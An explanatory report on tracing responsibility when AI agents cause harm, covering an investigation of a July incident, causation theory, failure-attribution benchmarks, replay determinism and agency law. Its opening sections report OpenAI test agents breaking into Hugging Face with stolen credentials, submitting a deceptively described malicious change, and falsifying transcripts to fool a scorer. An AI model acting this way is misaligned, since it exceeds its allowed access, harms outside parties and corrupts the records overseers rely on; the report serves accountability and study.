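Agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests that they hoped to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

The true share is probably higher than 7 per cent, because the search missed some cases, including one in the transcript of PHASEONE10841 itself, and more careful falsification would be harder to find. METR's best argument against large-scale tampering is reasonable but not conclusive. It saw crude tests but no half-successful attempts, which one would expect to find if agents had managed to rewrite their histories.

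OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR understood its transcripts to be the real ones that a scorer would have used if OpenAI had run one. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different record, or OpenAI may mean only attempts to erase earlier entries, which METR never saw succeed either.

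A court would be wrong to throw out 1,300 transcripts because 96 of them contain small tests. But if an agent could have tampered with the system that produced its transcript, the court should ask to see the transcript's commands in Hugging Face's log too.

### AI analysts investigating AI agents

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed their own trees of sub-agents. This work used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. Like Hugging Face, METR at first ran into safety filters, until OpenAI provided access without them.

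The analysts made mistakes a careful person probably would have avoided. One missed a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Their leniency is more worrying for anyone who wants to assign blame. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that reported this failed to make clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the report, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

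GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found no case of an analyst lying but is not confident that it would have noticed one. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another company's model, but only because the first models it tried were unavailable.

Some findings depend on the analysts more than others. If an analyst claims that a certain action wrote a certain message, a person can check by comparing the two texts, so the tracing test is fairly robust, at least for the 93 messages with an exact match. The figure of 700 attackers and the accounts of why agents joined depend more heavily on automated classification. METR says that it understands this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It adds that the work would have been impossible in the time available without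 AI, which seems plainly true.

### The terms of access

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits. OpenAI set the dates, and the two agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible.

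OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

Critics thought the team was too small and its brief too narrow. Some objected to the word "independent", since a company that can cut the text and decide whether to invite the same people next time has a good deal of influence even if it never uses those powers. One suggestion was that AI companies should give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and that the law should require this if necessary.

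METR concedes part of this. It writes that its staff knew a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The answer is candid, although readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

The record on attribution is better than the terms would suggest. METR found and reported that it had a minority of the evidence. OpenAI at first declined a request for broader data because collecting it would take too long, but later confirmed the gap with its own larger test and supplied the rest of the evidence. This worked because OpenAI chose to cooperate, and a company facing a large claim for damages might have supplied no more than 285 transcripts.

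### One company, hundreds of instances

OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible within a day of finding the Hugging Face credentials. Working out which agent did what took weeks, and that account is still incomplete.

Investigators know the main steps of the attack. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 asked the board for Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c found some the next day, and early on 11 July it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal private files. Another agent, CURRENT, reproduced the trick and posted the method for everyone. That afternoon an agent named JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

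The links between these steps are less certain. METR thinks 38148c was probably carrying out an assignment from another agent, MARB051, but this rests on one line of reasoning about having to report back, and the investigators had already left OpenAI's offices when they wrote it up. The two published accounts also differ. METR says 38148c found two working credentials, while OpenAI says an agent found 14. They are almost certainly describing the same event, since METR puts it at around 9:40 and OpenAI at 9:41. But OpenAI identifies its agents only by model, so outsiders have to use the times of events to match them to METR's names.

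Individual agents are also hard to sort into guilty and innocent. At least one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Agent 38148c had found the credentials and built the malicious dataset, but it vetoed the idea when another agent asked the board whether it could e-mail a dataset's owner under a pretext.

None of this affects the case for naming OpenAI. Nearly all the agents that METR could identify in the attack were instances of OpenAI's two models, running in OpenAI's own tests, and that would be equally clear from 30 per cent of the activity or from 90. It would matter if several companies' agents had shared the board, as in Arbel and colleagues' story of the householder, because each company would want to know whose agent had posted the credentials. If one message in a hundred were untraced, a board with some 63,000 messages would have more than 600 untraced messages,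 and the one with the credentials could be among them.

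## Finding which instance caused an outcome

Suppose every company in the traveller's case has kept complete and honest records, which the people who investigated the July attack didn't have. The records show that `81c4` left the 400-euro limit out of its message and that `9d07` ordered a seat for 2,300 euros. They still don't establish which instance caused the loss, because that depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, and a log contains only what did happen.

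### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers usually start with the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. There would have been no ticket if `9d07` had not placed the order, and `9d07` would presumably have turned the seat down if `81c4` had passed the limit on. The order and the omission therefore both count as causes. So do many other things, which is tolerable because other rules can narrow the list afterwards.

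More awkwardly, the but-for test sometimes finds no cause. Suppose the deployer sends any order above 1,000 euros to three reviewer instances, and the order goes out if at least two approve. All three approve the business-class ticket. If reviewer 1 had refused, the order would still have gone out by two votes to one, and the same is true of reviewers 2 and 3. By the but-for test, none of the approvals caused the order. This is *overdetermination*, in which there are more causes than the result needs. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses the example of an election won 11–0, in which no single vote made a difference.

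A race between instances causes a similar problem. Suppose `81c4` starts two sub-agents with the same instructions and both try to buy the last seat. One buys it, but the other would have bought it a moment later, so by the but-for test the first sub-agent did not cause the purchase.

Chockler and Halpern's remedy, taken from earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl, is to apply the test with some of the other facts changed. If reviewer 2 had refused, reviewer 1's approval would have been decisive, so it counts as a cause. An extra condition prevents this method from counting bystanders as causes. In the race, the slower sub-agent's request failed. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the faster sub-agent, nobody buys the seat, so the slower one is not a cause. An investigator can reason this way only if the log contains the failed request.

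Richard Wright's NESS test is a similar idea from legal theory, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the structural test. Under NESS, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Any two approvals were sufficient here, and each was necessary to its pair, so all three reviewers are again causes.

### Degree of responsibility

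Calling all three reviewers causes treats a 3–0 vote like a 2–1 vote, although a single refusal would have stopped the order only in the 2–1 case. Chockler and Halpern therefore give each cause a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause gets 0.

After a 3–0 vote, one other reviewer has to switch before reviewer 1's approval becomes decisive, so k = 1 and each reviewer has a degree of 1/2. After a 2–1 vote, either approver could have stopped the order alone, so k = 0 and each approver has a degree of 1. The reviewer who refused has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's vote became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

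These numbers add up to 1½ after the 3–0 vote and to 2 after the 2–1 vote, so a court could not use them directly to divide 2,300 euros. They also shrink as the panel grows. After a unanimous vote by 1,001 reviewers, each would have a degree of 1/501, and a deployer can enlarge a panel at very little cost by copying a reviewer.

Responsibility can still be traced to a single cause if the reviewers all went wrong for the same reason. Suppose they all read the same summary of the traveller's request, and it omitted the limit. If including the limit would have made them all refuse, the omission has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether there were three reviewers or 1,001. But the investigator gets this answer only by including the summary in the causal model, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the choice of variables may not be obvious. In their version of the race, where two children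 throw rocks at a bottle, the child whose rock arrives first gets either 1/2 or 1, depending on the model and on which imagined changes it allows. Two competent experts could therefore derive different numbers from the same logs.

If one deployer ran all three reviewers, their individual degrees of responsibility hardly matter, because the panel as a whole was decisive. But if three companies had each supplied one reviewer, each could truthfully say that its own approval didn't change the outcome. The degrees of responsibility at least give a reason not to excuse all three companies.

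### Knowledge, duty and foreseeability

An actor's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the actor considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. If nobody knows which rifle has it and all are equally likely, the marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

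Suppose reviewer 1 thought each of the other two reviewers was equally likely to approve or refuse, independently of the other. There is a 1/4 chance that both approve, which gives reviewer 1's approval a degree of responsibility of 1/2. There is a 1/2 chance that exactly one approves, which gives it a degree of 1. There is a 1/4 chance that both refuse, which stops the order and gives it a degree of 0. The average is ¼ × ½ + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 5/8. If reviewer 1 had seen no limit and reasonably estimated only a 10 per cent chance that the order exceeded one, its degree of blame for the overspending would be 1/10 × 5/8 = 1/16.

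A lawyer would reply that the reviewer should have asked about a limit. Chockler and Halpern allow for this in their example of a doctor who doesn't know about a well-documented side effect. The doctor's blame is zero given what he believed, but high given what he ought to have known. The formula works with either set of beliefs but can't determine which is right. It is unusually easy to check what information an AI instance had, because its context is text, but much harder to say what probabilities it gave to anything.

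By design, both measures leave out the actor's intentions, duties and available alternatives. A reviewer whose specific job was to compare prices with limits can get the same score as a sub-agent told to buy the cheapest option. Foreseeability affects the scores only through the probabilities, which somebody has to choose. Halpern's later paper considers a version that accounts for what is normal or typical, because this affects which events people call causes. That version probably fits the flight example better, because placing an order was `9d07`'s ordinary job, whereas dropping the customer's limit was unusual for `81c4`.

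### Software that looks for the decisive step

The flight has seven records, but a real job may have hundreds of steps, and reading them is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating the work and introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. For each failure, the task is to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

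Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled those by discussion. The software then had to match the labels. GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when given the whole log at once. It was best at finding the exact step when shown the log one step at a time, with 14.2 per cent accuracy, compared with about 11.6 per cent for random guessing.

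*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has since improved on those figures. On the same 184 failures, its method correctly identified the responsible agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the responsible step in 52.7 per cent. The method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, marks suspicious events, and follows each back to its source and forward to its effects. In one case, an agent fetched a table of films, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the second agent's reading of the table.

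Following these links matters because the step that looks worst is often not where the trouble began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent that made one wrong click and then spent its remaining steps on failed attempts to recover. A program that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the later failures as the cause.

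| Benchmark | Failures | Best result reported by | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184, natural | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 184, natural | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257, with planted errors | *RecordRoute* | not shown here | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | 218, natural | *RecordRoute* | not tested | 27.1% |
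| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, natural and long | *LongRCA Bench* | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The outlier, 90.9 per cent, comes from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). According to *ReCast* (2026), each run in Who&When Pro is a successful run with one error inserted, kept only if it then fails. This gives the labels a real causal basis, but the planted errors are also recognisable. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that processes one step at a time and can't compare steps. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one text-game agent and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs of another agent.

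In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 cases. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning. Once trained, RecordRoute also scores each record separately, so such clues may explain much of its success with planted errors. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, RecordRoute found the right step only 27 per cent of the time.

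Errors are even harder to trace in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects failed runs averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. In one, a travel-planning agent mistook a nightly room price for the price of two nights, and a later check corrected a different sum but not this one. The best method found the exact step in 24.1 per cent of cases and the responsible role in 51.1 per cent, though always naming the most common role for each type of task would score 40.3 per cent. On a 200-run subset with other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the best step score was 31.5 per cent. Newer models may do better, but at these rates the software should be used to choose where a person reads first, not to decide who pays for a failure.

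People don't agree on which step caused a failure either. Two LongRCA annotators labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much better agreement, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 in one domain and 0.67 in longer coding tasks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a benchmark with a single label is misleading because one failure can have several defensible explanations.

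Some of the disagreement is about rules rather than facts. Under the Who&When rule, the error in the flight is the omission by `81c4`, because it came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who made TraceElephant, use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later instance had the job of catching the mistake and could still have done so, its failure to catch it is the decisive step. If the three reviewers had been told the limit and asked to enforce it, then under this rule, the decisive step would be in the review. Someone will still have to judge whether a later instance had that duty, however much accuracy improves.

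Chen and colleagues also tested their software with incomplete records. It found the right step in 30 per cent of cases with the full record, but in only 17 per cent with just the agents' outputs. An investigator who can see the sub-agent's order but not the message that prompted it is in the second situation.

### Replaying the run with one change

A more direct way to test a causal claim is to rerun the job from a state saved just before the suspected mistake, with one thing changed, and compare the result with the original. For the flight, the investigator would restore `81c4` to the moment before it wrote to its sub-agent, add "400 euros at most" to the message, and see whether a new sub-agent still buys the seat.

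The new sub-agent must not buy a real ticket, so it needs a simulated agency. The simulation can replay the agency's recorded answers until the sub-agent asks a question that the original didn't. Someone then has to invent an answer, and the reliability of the result depends on how closely that answer matches what the real agency would have said. The investigator also needs the same model, which its provider may have withdrawn.

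Chen and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun systems from suspected steps and check what would have changed. This raised its accuracy in identifying the exact step responsible from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent when it had the correct answer to the task, and from 26.1 to 27.6 per cent when it did not. The gains are disappointingly small, but the tests do not separate how useful replay is from how well the software chose what to replay, so a person with a specific suspicion might benefit more from replay.

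### Why the same input can give different outputs

A rerun can end differently from the original even when nothing is changed, so it is hard to tell whether a deliberate change caused a different outcome. One reason is that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software is designed to pick one partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

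Setting the temperature to zero should in principle make a model's output repeatable, but it usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" through a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The test produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

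The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is the main reason the order varies, rather than the unpredictable finishing times of a chip's parallel parts, as many people had assumed. The traveller's sub-agent could therefore have chosen a different word, and then perhaps a different fare, because more people were using the service at that moment.

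The remedy is to do the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its own version. LMSYS also made the random choices repeatable by generating them from a recorded number, the *seed*, so the method works above temperature zero. At that time, its version did not support some common model designs, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging.

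An investigator can rely on this mode only if the deployer was using it when the sub-agent bought the ticket. Turning it on afterwards makes the reruns agree with one another, but not necessarily with the original run, because nobody recorded its batch sizes. A different chip or software version can also change the result. If the deployer did use the mode and kept the seed, the same set-up should reproduce the sub-agent's output word for word, which would be a strong check on the transcript.

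Without that, reruns can still estimate how often something happens. Suppose an investigator runs the sub-agent 200 times without the limit and 200 times with it, using different seeds. It buys the business-class seat in 180 of the runs without the limit and 4 of the runs with it. The rates are 90 and 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 85 to 93 and 1 to 5. If these rates are exact, at most 2 of every 90 purchases made without the limit would also have happened with it, so at least 88 depended on its absence. That is good evidence against `81c4`, provided the simulated agency was realistic.

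If the rates had been 70 and 60 per cent, the same reasoning would establish only that the missing limit caused at least 10 of every 70 purchases. How a court should treat that figure depends on the rules on uncertain causation. If the original sub-agent had the limit and bought the seat anyway, reruns might show that this happens in 2 per cent of runs, but not why it happened in this one.

### Asking the instance why

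What `9d07` wrote before it placed the order may be useful, as may its answer if someone reloads the transcript and asks, but neither replaces the steps above. Both are text generated by the model, and they may not match the calculation that led to the purchase. For example, a sub-agent could write "only flexible fares are valid on this route" when it actually bought the seat because its instructions said to finish quickly.

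A later instance is in an even weaker position. If it has different instructions or runs on a different model, it is just another reader of the log, and the benchmarks give some idea of how often such readers find the right step. Even with the same weights and the full transcript, its explanation is still a new prediction about what to write. The question can also steer its answer. If asked "why did you ignore the 400-euro limit?", it may apologise for ignoring a limit it never received.

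Automated investigators rely heavily on an agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, the accuracy of three general-purpose models fell by 42 to 46 percentage points, from between 56 and 59 per cent. The models were right to use the reasoning in those runs, because it often contained the planted mistake. But relying on it would mislead them if an agent had written a plausible but false account of itself.

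An instance's stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If `9d07` wrote that it bought the seat because the airline's agent had ruled out cheaper fares, the investigator can delete the agent's message and run the sub-agent another 200 times. If it buys the seat just as often, then even if its explanation sounds sincere, the message probably didn't affect the decision.

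## Agency law applied to AI instances

Suppose the logs and reruns have established that `81c4` left the 400-euro limit out of its message and that `9d07` bought the business-class seat. The traveller still doesn't know whether they have to pay for it. Courts have long dealt with disputes over purchases that one person made for another, so it helps to start with a human version of the case. A human assistant takes the place of `81c4`, and a runner whom the assistant hires for a single errand takes the place of `9d07`.

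The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute and the institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

### If people had booked the flight

Agency exists when one person, the principal, shows that another person, the agent, is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Paying someone isn't enough to make them an agent. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by Deborah DeMott, the chief drafter of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, cites *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a sponsor had given a website operator $8,000 but had no right to decide what the site published. The judges all agreed that the sponsor was not liable as a principal. By the same reasoning, a monthly subscription doesn't make the company behind an assistant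 app the subscriber's agent, though the subscriber's right to give the company instructions might.

An agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. The traveller had told the assistant 400 euros, so the assistant had no actual authority to spend 2,300. The result might be the same if the traveller had asked only for something cheap, since few people would think that covered a non-refundable seat in business class. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes has to go back and ask.

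The runner is a harder case. The assistant said only "book the cheapest seat the agency has", and the agency had one seat. The runner reasonably believed that booking it was authorized, but actual authority also requires that belief to accord with what the traveller conveyed, and the traveller conveyed a limit. So the runner probably lacked actual authority too, without having done anything wrong.

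The traveller may have to pay even so. An agent with *apparent authority* can commit the principal to a deal if the other side reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and if that belief goes back to something the principal did. DeMott discusses two cases that fall on opposite sides of this line:

- In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company used recitals to compare live singers with its recordings. Its agent had permission to promise the singers payment only out of each recital's revenue, but promised them unconditional payment, which was normal in the music business. The singers knew nothing of the restriction, and the court held the company to the promise.
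- In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an e-mail address at Recovery Express ordered scrap railcars, took them away, and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. He had no position at the company. The court held that an address shows some association but no authority to buy railcars. Otherwise even the night watchman could sign the president's contracts.

The flight is closer to *Kidd*. The traveller had approved an agent to book flights, and the agency received a token with the scope `flights:book`. Unlike an e-mail address, that scope indicates what the token's holder may do, and people do pay 2,300 euros for business class. A limit that the agency never heard about would therefore probably not help the traveller against the agency. If the runner had mentioned the limit, it would help, because the agency could no longer reasonably believe that the traveller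 would pay more. The agency also could not reasonably believe that the traveller had authorised an order for thirty business-class seats, whatever the token allowed.

The traveller could not improve their position by hiding their involvement. If the assistant had bought the seat in the assistant's own name, the traveller would be an *undisclosed principal*, who can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than the seller would reasonably have assumed if it had known about the principal. When an agent logs in with the traveller's password, the seller knows who the customer is but not that an agent is acting. The rule doesn't neatly cover this reverse case, but it is hard to see why concealing the agent should leave the traveller better off than concealing the principal.

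If the agency had good reason to doubt the order, there was no apparent authority, but a traveller who flew anyway may have ratified the purchase. *Ratification* is later approval of an unauthorised act. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, effective ratification requires the principal to honour the deal as if the agent had had actual authority all along. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires a conscious decision to approve, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A traveller who read the confirmation e-mail, saw the price and boarded has probably ratified the purchase, but one who first saw the price on a card statement five weeks later probably hasn't, though they may have to explain why the extra legroom didn't alert them. Ratification has to cover the entire deal, as the Australian law firm Sprintlaw notes in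 its guide for clients, so the traveller can't keep the seat and pay only 400 euros for it.

When an agent appoints a *subagent*, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, so the traveller wouldn't need to find the runner in order to complain. The agent also needs authority to make the appointment. According to Kolt, an agent usually has that authority if it reasonably believes, based on something the principal conveyed, that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency and it can't reach the principal. An app that tells its users it will start helpers has partly met the first condition.

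Responsibility for an agent's actions changes little when its task ends. A human agent's actual authority ends when the agent dies or has notice that it has been revoked, but neither event undoes a contract the agent has already made. Apparent authority can last longer, until the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised. An agency that honours a cancelled token because its list of cancellations is five minutes old would therefore have a decent argument that the instance had apparent authority.

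The booking agency's role is less clear. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, it is sometimes uncertain whether an intermediary is one party's agent, a subagent, an agent for several principals or only a supplier of services, and the role can change during a single transaction. If the agency sold the seat on the airline's behalf, the airline may be responsible for what the agency said about fares. If the agency acted for the traveller, it owed the traveller loyalty and could not also represent the airline in the sale without the traveller's informed consent.

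Harm to outsiders falls under separate rules. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer in any way. If the runner broke into the agency's database to look for a cheaper fare, the employer would probably be liable, because the break-in was part of the errand. If the runner broke in to get a celebrity's itinerary to sell to a newspaper, the break-in would be a frolic, the legal term for conduct outside the scope of employment. A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, provided the harm was foreseeable.

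### Why software is not a legal agent

None of these rules applies directly to `81c4` and `9d07`. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, which includes companies, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Its commentary classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott compares them to a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine. Even if programs counted as persons, the definition of agency would fit them poorly, because it requires the agent's consent and nobody asks a sub-agent for that.

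If 700 employees had left their assigned tests to break into another company, as OpenAI's instances did in July, their employer could argue that they were on a "frolic", meaning that they were acting for themselves. Under DeMott's view, OpenAI couldn't make that argument about its instances, because a malfunctioning program is legally like any other malfunctioning equipment, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. OpenAI could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

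Under the same view, the traveller also loses a defence. A person doesn't have to honour a deal made by a human agent who had neither actual nor apparent authority. But a fax machine has no authority to exceed, so a traveller whose "machine" ordered the wrong ticket has to rely on ordinary contract law, such as the rules on mistake.

Ratification is also hard to apply to AI agents. The American Law Institute reports a Ninth Circuit case in which the plaintiff argued that five defendants had ratified an unlawful advertising text message. The court held that they could not ratify the act of a sender that wasn't their agent. Read strictly, that rule would exclude every purchase by an AI agent. A traveller who knowingly uses a 2,300-euro ticket bought by an AI agent would surely still have to pay for it, but a court might need to treat taking the flight as acceptance of the airline's offer rather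 than as ratification.

Some scholars dispute the Restatement's position. Kolt points out that its commentary qualifies the position with the words "at present" and cites only one supporting article, omitting earlier work that disagreed. Matthew Scherer, one of the scholars he quotes, argues that agency law already expects agents to use judgement and sometimes to defy instructions, which describes an AI agent better than it describes a fax machine. A possible compromise is to apply agency law more fully as software becomes more autonomous, but Simon Chesterman replies that agency is least useful in those cases because it presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility. Chesterman's view seems more persuasive in the ticket dispute, because calling `9d07` an agent would give the agency a second party to blame, but that party could not pay.

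### How statutes attribute the purchase anyway

American legislators dealt with the simpler part of this problem around 2000. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. DeMott points out that, despite the name, this is not an agent in the legal sense. UETA's official commentary calls it a machine and the tool of whoever uses it. Under the act, two such programs can form a valid contract even if nobody knew the terms.

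The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, provided the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act does not settle how to decide whom those actions are attributable to. This is obvious for a vending machine but harder for `tripbot-3`, which belongs to one company, runs on another person's instructions, and may use a third party's model.

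UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, addressed attribution in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL 2025). It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, for instance in a platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

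The guide suggests identifying the user by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. These factors conflict in the flight case. The deployer controls almost everything about how `tripbot-3` runs, but the traveller asked for the flight and would take it. The traveller is probably the better answer, since the ticket would serve no purpose of the deployer's own.

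Article 7 attributes the output to a person instead of to the software. It doesn't help prove that the order came from `9d07`, so the agency still needs its tokens and signatures for that. It also doesn't determine who ultimately bears the loss. The guide leaves existing agency law in place, along with any claim the traveller has against the company that provides the system.

Article 8, which is optional, would give the traveller a possible way out. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

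1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

A traveller who set a limit of 400 euros has a fair case on the first condition, though a published warning that `tripbot-3` sometimes loses limits would weaken it. The second condition is harder to meet, because the agency could not tell from the order that this customer wanted to fly cheaply. If a glitch had raised the price to 230,000 euros, or if `9d07` had mentioned the limit during the negotiation, the agency should have known something was wrong. The result is close to the one under apparent authority, even though the Model Law treats the software as a tool.

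Companies that deal with each other regularly can write their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft for that purpose, being prepared for the European Law Institute. In 2025 the Institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumers. These are also only a model, but they are aimed at people in the traveller's position.

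### The chatbot at Air Canada

The decision usually cited on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling, but the reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied within a week, and spent months arguing with the airline by e-mail. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused to pay the refund.

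In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been just as remarkable if a human employee had given the information, since employers are responsible for what employees tell customers in the course of their work.

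Moffatt won without any agency law. The tribunal applied *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care over its accuracy, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the company had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (Two of its additions seem to be ten dollars out. On its own figures for fares and taxes, the award should have been $670.88.)

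Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had used. Nobody identified the model, let alone the instance, and the record of the conversation was a screenshot the customer had kept. The tribunal could still hold the airline responsible because the parties agreed that the chatbot's words had appeared on Air Canada's website.

The case has limits as a precedent. It is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. The customer had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. The case also concerned advice given directly to a human. If the airline's agent had falsely told `9d07` that only flexible fares were valid, the traveller would have to show reliance on a statement they never saw. A court could reasonably accept reliance through software, much as it would through a human assistant, but *Moffatt* doesn't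 decide the point.

### Three ways to judge the people behind the software

If the software can't be at fault, courts need a way to judge the people and companies that use it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI systems risky agents without intentions. According to Kolt, they argue that courts can ascribe intentions to such systems and apply objective standards, without having to discover what a program meant to do. They add that replacing a human agent with an AI should not reduce the care people owe. In the flight case, a court could compare the failure to pass on the customer's budget with what a competent human assistant would have done. A human assistant who forgot the budget would have been careless, so the deployer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model didn't intend to overspend.

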